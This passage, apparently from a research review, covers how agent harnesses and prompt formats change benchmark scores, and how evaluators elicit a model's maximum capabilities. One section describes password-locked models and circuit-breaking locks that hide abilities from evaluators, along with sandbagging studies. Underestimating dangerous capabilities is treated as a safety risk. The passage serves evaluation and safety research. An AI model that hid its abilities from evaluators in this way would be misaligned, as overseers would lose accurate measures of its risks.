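Each copy of the model scored at least 25 points lower in the other harness than in the one it was trained with. Training on thousands of solutions from mini-swe-agent taught the model to solve more than half of the problems in that harness, but did not improve on the 22.0% it had scored in OpenHands before this training.

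OpenHands offers more kinds of tools than the other harness and returns more structured results, so solutions in the two harnesses may follow different steps. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing the whole harness, including the format of tool calls.

Other developers' models had the same weakness. Peng and colleagues measured 54.9% for OpenSWE-32B in mini-swe-agent but 3.6% in Kimi-CLI, another coding harness. Scale-SWE, whose developers had reported 64.0% in OpenHands, produced only malformed tool calls in the other two harnesses. The researchers trained the Orchard model on examples from both OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. It scored 62.1% and 64.3% in those harnesses and 45.0% in Kimi-CLI, which was not used in its training. Orchard's training also included more problems and two teacher models, so the variety of harnesses may not be the only reason it transferred better.

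### The ceiling of an interface and the mismatch of a model

A model can do badly in a harness because the harness offers poor tools or because the model uses good tools badly. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, separate these causes mathematically. They define a harness's ceiling *C* as the best result that any model could achieve with it. The mismatch *M* is what a particular model loses by choosing worse actions than the best possible ones. The model's result is then

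$$J = C - M$$

Here *J* is the model's expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the behaviour of a reference model. The mismatch is

$$M = \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here *s* is a situation the model reaches, $\pi$ gives the model's probability for each action, and $\pi^*$ gives the best possible probabilities. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets are and is zero when they match. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ reduces the weight of later steps.

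Mu and colleagues tested this on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-2B in one harness, then changed only how the tasks were presented. The harness described each web page as a JSON object with fields for the instruction, the page's state and the available actions. In one test they reversed the order of these fields. In others they displayed the available actions as a list or changed the codes that stood for them.

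| Presentation | Situations where the preferred action changed | Mismatch *M* | Result *J* | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.015 | 0.423 | 85.0% |
| Fields reversed | 52.0% | 0.484 | −0.046 | 19.2% |
| Menu as a list | 9.2% | 0.023 | 0.415 | 86.0% |
| Action codes shifted | 27.7% | 0.148 | 0.289 | 57.1% |
| Action codes reversed | 30.0% | 0.130 | 0.308 | 68.2% |

In every row, *J* and *M* add up to about 0.438, which is the ceiling. The best possible decisions never changed, so the fall from 85.0% to 19.2% came entirely from how the model responded to the new order. This result isolates the effect of format unusually well, but it comes from a small model trained on a narrow set of tasks in one fixed layout. A larger model with more varied training might barely react to the same change.

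When a new harness also changes the available tools, both terms can move. Suppose that it raises the ceiling from 0.60 to 0.64 but raises the mismatch from 0.02 to 0.10. The result falls from 0.58 to 0.54, so the new harness looks worse. If further training then reduces the mismatch to 0.03, the result rises to 0.61. In general, the retrained model beats the original one in its old harness when its remaining mismatch is below

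$$(C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}) + M_{\text{old}}$$

Mu and colleagues found this pattern when they added a tool that performs two clicks at once. The trained model did worse with the tool at first, but after further training it did better than a copy trained for just as long in the old harness. Of the nine harness changes they tried that initially lowered the model's result, all seven that raised the ceiling led to a better result than the original after retraining, and the two that lowered the ceiling did not.

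Nobody knows the best possible actions for real coding agents, so Mu and colleagues used a stronger model's choices as a substitute to estimate the ceiling and mismatch of Qwen3.5-9B in five coding harnesses. The model's accuracy on a set of command-line tasks ranged from 47.9% to 64.1% across the harnesses. Ranking the harnesses by estimated ceiling minus estimated mismatch gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy, but ranking them by either estimate alone did not.

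The sizes of the estimates are much less reliable. In this test, the true difference between ceiling and mismatch should equal the model's chance of success. For the lowest-scoring harness, the estimate was −0.168, although the model completed 47.9% of the tasks. The top two harnesses had almost identical estimates, 0.297 and 0.296, so their order could easily have been reversed.

### Knowing the task and knowing the interface

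Another way to isolate the causes is to teach a model the task and the interface separately. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani et al., 2026) distinguishes task competence, the knowledge and reasoning needed to solve a problem, from interface competence, the ability to carry out the solution in a particular harness.

They first trained Qwen3-4B on successful examples from a larger model, using either one harness or three. On one benchmark, BFCL, the model had to complete a task through a series of function calls. The harnesses differed mainly in whether the model had to write these as native tool calls, JSON or Python code. The table gives success rates in percent.

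| Harnesses in training | Native calls | JSON | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 33.5 | 28.2 |
| Native calls only | 53.8 | 0.1 | 14.2 |
| JSON only | 23.4 | 47.7 | 30.7 |
| Python only | 31.5 | 33.8 | 47.7 |
| All three | 60.2 | 50.2 | 49.1 |

Training on native calls almost eliminated the model's ability to do the same kind of task with JSON. Success with XML, which was not in the training data, also fell from 20.6% to 2.5%. Training on all three formats avoided these losses, and the model did better with each one than a model trained on that format alone. With XML, though, it did about as well as the untrained model.

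Lee, Rahmani and colleagues created a form of practice they call harness rehearsal to test whether the model had lost task knowledge or only the ability to use the interface. They told the model exactly which operations to perform, so it only had to carry them out in the target harness. One exercise was to list the files in a folder, take the first name that did not start with a dot, and create a new file with that name in its title.

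They then compared rehearsal with training on full solutions from other harnesses. The next table shows success rates in the target harness, in percent.

| Training | BFCL | MedAgentBench | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 3.7 | 18.0 |
| Solutions from other harnesses | 8.5 | 2.0 | 19.8 |
| Rehearsal in the target harness | 32.5 | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| Both | 58.8 | 34.4 | 37.0 |
| Solutions from the target harness | 55.2 | 21.7 | 54.7 |

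On BFCL, each kind of training alone made the model worse, but combining them made it much better. The solutions from other harnesses must have taught the model something useful that it could apply once it had practised with the target interface. The Reasoning Gym result supports this interpretation because rehearsal there was only copying out an answer given in the prompt.

But the separation isn't complete. On Reasoning Gym, the combination was still almost 18 points below training on solutions from the target harness, so some of what a model needs to learn may depend on the task and the interface together.

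Rehearsal also caused the same damage as ordinary training. After practising only native calls, the model completed no BFCL tasks with JSON and 0.1% with Python. Since the exercises contained little about how to solve the tasks, the damage probably came from learning the interface.

### Does reinforcement learning cause the same damage?

Lee, Rahmani and colleagues also trained models with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, and did not see a similar collapse. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with medical records, they started from the untrained model and trained it only in the benchmark's own harness. Its success rate rose from 36.1% to 59.8% in that harness and barely changed with native calls, from 24.3% to 25.1%. Supervised training in the same harness had lowered success with native calls to 18.6%.

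This is encouraging, but the contrast is weaker than the BFCL results might suggest. The difference between 24.3% and 18.6% is within the margin of error. The researchers ran reinforcement learning only on MedAgentBench and Reasoning Gym, not on BFCL, where supervised training had been most harmful. And although reinforcement learning did no damage, the new skill hardly carried over, since success with native calls barely improved.

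The difference may be because the supervised training trained the model on every token in the examples, including the harness's messages, while reinforcement learning trained it only on the tokens it wrote. This can't explain why Peng and colleagues found so little transfer, because they excluded the harness's messages from their supervised training.

Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning can weaken a model's performance in another harness. Mu and colleagues trained their models by rewarding completed tasks, and as one model improved with the double-click tool, its result in the original harness fell. Overall, reinforcement learning seems less likely than supervised training to destroy a model's ability to use other interfaces, but it doesn't seem to make the model independent of its harness.

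A model's familiarity with a harness can also affect how much it appears to gain from training. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites *Polar*, a study in which reinforcement learning improved a Qwen model by 0.6 points in Qwen's own harness and 22.6 points in Codex. Part of the larger gain may have come from learning the format, as with the mathematical models trained in mismatched templates.

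### Tool habits in commercial models

Commercial developers rarely disclose which tools they use in training, so outsiders have to infer their effect from how the models behave. In July 2026, Ronacher reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields to calls to Pi's `edit` tool, a fault he did not find in older Claude models. An item in the list of edits might look like this:

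```json
{
  "oldText": "...",
  "newText": "...",
  "requireUnique": true
}
```

The schema has no `requireUnique` field, so Pi rejected the whole call and prompted the model to retry. In the cases Ronacher inspected, the model got the old and new text exactly right but put them in a call that didn't match the schema.

The fault depended heavily on context. A simple request to edit a file did not produce it, but when Ronacher continued one user's long session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's attempts failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation halved the failure rate, and strict mode eliminated the failures.

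Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code's editing tool has a simpler structure with one optional field. Claude Code also accepts several alternative names for arguments and silently removes fields it doesn't recognise. If Anthropic trained the models in such a harness, a call with an invented field could still complete the task and earn a reward.

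This explanation fits the kind of error and why only newer models made it, but Ronacher presents it as a hypothesis, and Anthropic has not published the details that would confirm it. The 20% figure comes from one user's session and counts failed calls rather than failed tasks. A model that corrects its call on the second attempt loses some time but may still finish the task.

Other model families also respond differently to particular tools and instructions. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT models tended to edit code with `apply_patch`. Grok-4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, but better with two separate tools. Line numbers helped most models read files but hindered Grok. Claude models worked well when told to make at least 50 tool calls, whereas Gemini and Grok often responded to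 the same instruction with empty calls.

Gupta and colleagues built one harness for seven model families, with small adjustments for preferences like these. Models using it matched or exceeded their developers' published scores in 61 of 66 comparisons, so a model evidently doesn't need its developer's complete harness to perform well. But these results include the adjustments, so they don't show how well the models would have done without them.

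### Is the choice of model more important than the harness?

Few studies have compared several models in several harnesses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) examined earlier tests of a group of well-known models on nine agent benchmarks. Only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same harness.

Li and colleagues ran a much fuller comparison using recent models. They tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude and GPT in their developers' own harnesses. The next table gives the difference, in points, between the best and worst model in each shared harness, and between the best and worst shared harness for each model.

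| Benchmark | Between models in the same harness | Between harnesses with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4, difficult command-line tasks | 43–54 | 6–27 |
| TUA-Bench, general terminal tasks | 4–15 | 5–14 |
| ALE-CLI, professional tasks | 8–15 | 6–16 |

On Terminal-Bench 4, the model clearly mattered more than the harness. On the other two benchmarks, they mattered about equally. Li and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which the harness had less influence. In ALE-Claw, scores varied more between models than between harnesses. In *The Scaffold Effect*, changing the harness affected cost a lot but success only a little.

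The harness can still decide a comparison between two strong models. These are the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4, in percent:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| Pi | 30.2 | 60.3 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| Developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2 | 55.6 |

Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in Pi. Li and colleagues counted only one attempt at each of the 63 tasks, so chance could explain the smaller differences, but a 38-point swing is too large to dismiss as chance.

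The run records show that only some of these differences came from the format of tool calls. Tool design did affect the result in OpenHands, which stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This happened in 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 kept sending an edit call without a required argument. Kimi K3 avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

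Other failures came from missing time limits rather than notation. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs got stuck on a command that never finished. In one image-editing task, Kimi made the same mistake in Pi and openJiuwen, and both times the program hung waiting for more input. In Pi, it hung until the whole task ran out of time. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and returned an error, which Kimi used to find the mistake and complete the task.

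A low benchmark score can mean that an agent solves few problems or that it often breaks down. To separate the two, *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a run is valid, meaning that it ends normally with something the grader can use. If an agent gets credit only for valid runs, the others lower its score just as the unreadable answers described earlier do. In tests of four harnesses on six benchmarks, the harness with the most valid runs for a model didn't always have the best task results. Changing the harness can therefore make an agent more reliable without making it better at the task.

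Models do not always do best in their developers' own harnesses, as they would if familiarity mattered most. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude got its highest score with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT never got its highest score with Codex. A developer's harness may suit its model well but still have weaker tools or handle errors worse than a competitor's. In Mu and colleagues' terms, such a harness could have both low mismatch and a low ceiling.

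## How much must an evaluator know about a model's training to find out what it can do?

An outside evaluator usually gets access to a finished model, and perhaps a guide to its chat template, but not a description of the formats in its training data. If those formats affect the model's scores, the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model can't do something. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that mistake could lead a developer to release the model without enough safeguards.

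### The argument from format to underestimation

The worry rests on a short argument:

1. A model's score in one format shows at least what the model can do.
2. The gap between that score and the model's best score depends on format mismatch, the difference between the test format and the formats in training.
3. Evaluators can't read the mismatch from the model's architecture, meaning the design of its network as distinct from the values it learned in training.
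4. An evaluator who doesn't know the training formats may therefore underestimate the model.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, give definitions that make the argument more precise. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it with some reasonable prompt, which is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. If $a(f)$ is the model's accuracy in format *f*, and *F* is the set of reasonable formats, then

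$$a(f) \le \max_{g \in F} a(g)$$

A model's real accuracy is almost by definition a minimum for what it can do, but its measured score can be too high because of luck, a lenient judge or leaked questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions from their openings, so its MATH-500 score may overstate how well it solves new problems.

Experiments in which researchers controlled the training give good support to the claim that the gap depends on mismatch. Peng and colleagues trained two copies of one Qwen3 model in different harnesses, and each copy did much worse in the other's harness. But mismatch isn't the only cause of a low score. Qwen2.5-3B did about 6 points better on simple word problems without its own template, and GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in OpenAI's own harness. An evaluator who knew the training format and used only that would have missed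 these models' best results.

The evidence that architecture doesn't reveal mismatch is strong. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) follows a single training run and reports when the model became competent at answering factual questions in each of six formats:

| Format | When the model became competent |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 steps |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 steps |
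| Answering an open question | 85,000 steps |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 steps |
| Negated multiple choice | 868,000 steps |
| Verifying a statement | A later stage of training on long texts |

An evaluator who tested this model after 500,000 steps would have got very different impressions from open questions and negated ones. Being able to use a format also didn't mean the model could retrieve every fact with it. When the model could already retrieve a fact in another format, it could retrieve that fact by sentence completion at the expected step in only 31.9% of cases, compared with 72.3% for multiple choice.

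The conclusion applies to some models more than others. Evaluators run a serious risk of underestimating small base models, agents trained in one harness, and some larger open models. For example, gpt-oss-120b's leaderboard score was less than half of OpenAI's figure. The risk looks much smaller for frontier models on short exam questions, since changing the prompt barely affected their LSAT scores.

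The argument also assumes that an evaluator who doesn't know the training formats has no other way to find a format that works.

### Searching over formats and adding examples

The most direct substitute is to try many formats and keep the best. If a share *p* of the candidates work well, and the evaluator tries *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of formats work well, an evaluator who tries 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding one that does, and trying 60 raises the chance to 95%. Extra tries don't help if none of the candidates resembles a format that works. FormatSpread can search hundreds of combinations of labels and punctuation with little compute, but none of them would produce the channels of OpenAI's harmony format.

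Taking the highest score across many prompt formats also overstates the model's ability, because that score is partly due to luck. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the format on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

Evaluators may have to repeat the search for a suitable prompt format for each task. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study, a letter-only format reversed the result on common-sense questions but was unsuitable for the logic problems. With the original format, all 12 fine-tuned models had shown a deficit on the common-sense questions, so getting the same result from many models doesn't show that the format is sound.

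Solved examples are another easy substitute for practice during training, since they show the model what kind of answer to give, but they don't fully replace it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared base models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, even though every prompt contained five solved examples.

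Poorly chosen examples can also lower a score, as the official ones did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An evaluator who tries only one set may miss one that works much better.

### Clues from the model and its developer

A model's output can reveal some of the formats it was trained on. Mavrin recovered several of gpt-oss-20b's tools by recording which ones it tried to call when the prompt defined none. This worked partly because OpenAI had published the template, which let him write prompts in the right layout. It would be harder on a commercial service that hides the raw tokens. Sampling can also miss behavior that the model rarely shows.

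Reproducing the developer's published score is a good check on the whole setup. Mavrin's harness nearly matched OpenAI's score, so it was reasonable to conclude that the harness had no major faults left for that benchmark. But a match shows only that the evaluator did about as well as the developer. Gupta and colleagues' shared harness sometimes beat the developers' own figures, so a published score isn't necessarily the best a model can do. A setup that works for repairing software may also work poorly for biology questions or web browsing.

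METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, recommends a related check in its elicitation guidelines. The evaluator runs the full procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and sees whether the score is about as expected. This can expose faults in the evaluator's software, but not a mismatch that affects only the new model.

### Does fine-tuning set an upper limit?

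An evaluator who can train the model may not need to know the formats used in its original training, because the model can learn the evaluator's format instead. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers, is still the most widely adopted elicitation method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). The score after fine-tuning may not be the highest that anyone could get from the model.

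Chess experiments with GPT-3.5 in 2024 cast doubt on this. One group of prompts gave the whole game so far in a single message, in standard chess notation. Another group gave the same moves one at a time, as alternating user and assistant messages. Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25% across the prompts that nearly always produced a properly written move.

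The researcher then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each prompt format. Fine-tuning largely removed the differences among the single-message formats, but the copies trained on alternating messages still made more illegal moves. The difference in move quality was less clear. A related GPT-3.5 model that continued text made illegal moves at most about 0.25% of the time, and none of the fine-tuned chat models matched its consistency. An evaluator who had fine-tuned only with alternating messages would therefore have underestimated the model's ability.

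The result comes from one model and one game. Critics replied that the training may have used too little data or that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have changed the model too little to close the gap. They also noted that GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in standard notation, which would make chess an unusually severe case. These objections limit how widely the result applies, but outside evaluators often work under the same conditions, with little data and no control over how a service trains the model.

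A later experiment with GPT-4o-mini found that format can affect how a learned skill generalises. The researcher trained the model on 256 tweets to classify text as positive or negative, using a different pair of labels in each run. The skill carried over to French with all four pairs. But when prompted to give the opposite of the usual evaluation, only models trained with natural labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative", ever succeeded, and not those trained with arbitrary labels, such as "Horizontal" and "Vertical".

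The choice of training examples also affects the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. A score after fine-tuning is therefore also a lower bound on what the model can do. It is often a much better bound than prompting alone gives, but different training could still raise it.

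### Models that hide an ability behind a password

The limiting case for format sensitivity is a model that performs well only when the prompt contains a particular string. An evaluator who doesn't know the string has almost no chance of guessing it. Greenblatt and colleagues built models of this kind to measure how well elicitation works when the hidden ability is known in advance:

1. They trained a capable model to give good answers when the password was present and to imitate a much weaker model when it was absent.
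2. They fine-tuned this locked model on the task without using the password.
3. They compared its new score with the score it could reach with the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a complete program. Fine-tuning on one locked ability could also unlock others, even those locked with a different password.

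The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from the weaker Llama-7B model did not restore the locked models to full performance. If evaluators had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning could often recover most of the ability, unless the demonstrations were too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations.

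*The Elicitation Game* (2025) adds a model with a more robust lock, based on a training technique called circuit-breaking. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual ability of both this model and an ordinary password-locked one, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal values while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the new model's ability. The researchers found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

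A deliberate password lock may be easier to overcome than the awkward layout in the chess experiments because the model has less to learn. A password-locked model already gives good answers to nearly the same prompt, with only the password added, so fine-tuning has little to change. In the chess experiments, the whole arrangement of the game changed. Quick recovery from a password lock is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee quick recovery from every format mismatch.

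### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose a way to compare models without knowing their training data. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data or choosing that data by its effect on benchmark scores. This differs from training on the test questions themselves. They consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes a comparison misleading when one model has had more practice than another.

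Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same large set of practice questions before testing it. They tried this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. To compare models that used different amounts of computation, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute.

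| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' advantage before practice | About 7 points | About 19 points |
| Newer models' advantage after practice | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |
| Practice examples | About 100,000 | About 600,000 |
| Average change in a model's rank | 4.8 places | 7.7 places |
| Largest change in a model's rank | 16 places | 21 places |

Like GPT-NeoX-20B, the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, and all of them scored at chance on MMLU before practice. Afterwards they followed much the same trend as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models. With practice, MMLU scores also start to rise above chance at about one-seventeenth of the pretraining compute. An evaluator who uses models without this practice to predict when an ability will appear could therefore expect it much too late.

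The newer models might also have done better because they had seen leaked questions, so the researchers tested them on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in two formats. The newer models had no clear advantage when the program compared the probabilities of the full answers, but they had a large one when the same questions had lettered options. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the lettered options. This is good evidence that the newer models were better at multiple choice and didn't simply remember more of the questions.

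The method has limits. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach mathematics as well as a format, so the score afterwards may partly reflect what the model learned from that training rather than what it knew before. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The method also requires a lot of suitable practice material, which may not exist for specialised or dangerous tasks.

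Wang and Heckel reduce the need for training material by using reinforcement learning in two stages. The model is first trained on one question with a known answer, to learn the format. It is then trained on the test questions without their answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often. On GSM8K with a very small model, this took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for supervised training. The rank correlation between models' results on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

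Some large differences between models shrank when the models were given the same practice. Liu and colleagues had reported MATH-500 scores of 0.6% for a Llama base model further trained on mathematical questions and answers, and 50.0% for its version trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and Heckel measured 40.5% and 46.3% after giving both models the same practice. However, models trained to imitate the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead.

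The method also raised scores on a test of medical diagnosis, from 21.9% to 42.3% for Gemma-3-1B and from 69.4% to 86% for a 4-billion-parameter medical version of Gemma. One small Qwen model had to learn the format first. When the researchers skipped that stage, the model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies.

Familiarity with the format probably doesn't explain all of these gains. Rewarding the most common answer can also make a model more consistent, which raises its average score even if it could already use the format. Wang and Heckel note that their method is unsuitable for writing code, because two correct programs can differ, and they have not tried it on agents.

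### A fair comparison and a model's maximum

Giving two models the same practice makes it fair to compare them, but someone assessing danger needs to know how well one model could perform with the preparation that suits it best. Suppose two models both score 70% after identical practice, but better tools would raise one to 74% and the other to 85%. The comparison would underestimate what the second model can do by 15 points.

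OpenAI looked for a maximum of this kind before it released the gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used reinforcement learning with web browsing, and for cybersecurity, it had the model practice breaking into test systems. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" capability level in both areas.

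The comparison favored gpt-oss, which had received special training. Because it still trailed, the result was more reassuring for a decision about release. The same comparison would have been a poor way to decide which model had learned more from its original training.

### How much elicitation is enough?

No fixed amount of effort guarantees that an evaluator has found the best a model can do. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's position in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They define elicitation as finding the score a model could probably reach if it were enhanced as much as a motivated bad actor would enhance it, including through fine-tuning, better prompts and more computation per answer. They consider requiring more effort than that too conservative, and they leave open how much is right. The elicitation protocol from the UK's AI Security Institute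 reflects the same concern about malicious users.

METR's 2024 guidelines are more specific about format. They divide failures into three groups:

| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model fails to follow simple formatting, or the prompt gives the wrong syntax for a tool | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on practice tasks, but count it if it remains in the test |
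| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it during the test, or treat it as real after a reasonable attempt on practice tasks |

A model's failure is more likely to be spurious if it repeatedly goes in the same direction, and if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it. At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to find one.

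This procedure would catch many format problems that are visible in the records of a run, such as malformed tool calls and cut-off answers. It is less likely to catch a mismatch that produces well-formed but wrong answers. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled far fewer facts from plain text than from Markdown, but no single wrong answer would have shown that the layout was the cause. Evaluators would have to compare formats to find that kind of loss. METR also calls its recommendations informed guesses, because it had not tested whether the three groups behave as it expects.

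### What developers disclose

Developers can make much of this search unnecessary. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The harness guide is close to what an evaluator needs to avoid a mismatch in tools, and OpenAI could provide it without sharing the training data.

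METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. Readers may therefore not have all the information METR used.

Developers can also let outsiders examine how they elicit a model's capabilities. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for fine-tuning gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR therefore had some influence over OpenAI's search for the model's maximum capabilities, but no time for an open-ended search of its own.

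Public documents are often less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 75% for explaining why its elicitation would match that of potential attackers. The developer listed fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, but left out details such as how much compute it would use for fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies a similar standard to academic research, and argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration.

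The most useful disclosure about prompt format would be fairly short. It would include the exact template, the names and schemas of the tools used in training, the recommended settings and reply length, and the harness behind each published score. OpenAI's documents for gpt-oss covered the template but not the tools behind its benchmark scores. Evaluators need to know much more about the training data to rule out leaked questions or explain why a format works.

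### Testing new kinds of AI system

Black-box testing uses only a system's inputs and outputs. Evaluators can therefore use the same general procedure on systems with unfamiliar designs, but not most of the same settings.

An evaluator can still choose formats using practice tasks that are separate from the test tasks, read the failed runs, count unreadable answers, repeat the test, and ask a second team to improve the result. None of these steps requires the system to be a language model with a chat template.

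The evaluator has to learn a new system's input format, tools, stopping signals and suitable time limits, and may even have to change the scoring. The usual log-likelihood formula, for example, assumes that text is built from left to right, so it doesn't directly suit a diffusion model. METR's list of spurious failures came from experience with earlier models, so an evaluator can't assume that the same failures will be easy to fix in a new system.

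A low score from a new kind of system is weak evidence that it lacks an ability until the evaluator knows how to operate it well. One way to test the usual elicitation methods is with a locked model, a copy of the system that the developer has trained to hide a known ability. The evaluator could then measure how much of that ability the methods recover. Success would show that they work on the new design for at least one kind of hidden ability, though a naturally occurring mismatch between the prompt format and the system's training might still be harder to overcome than the lock.
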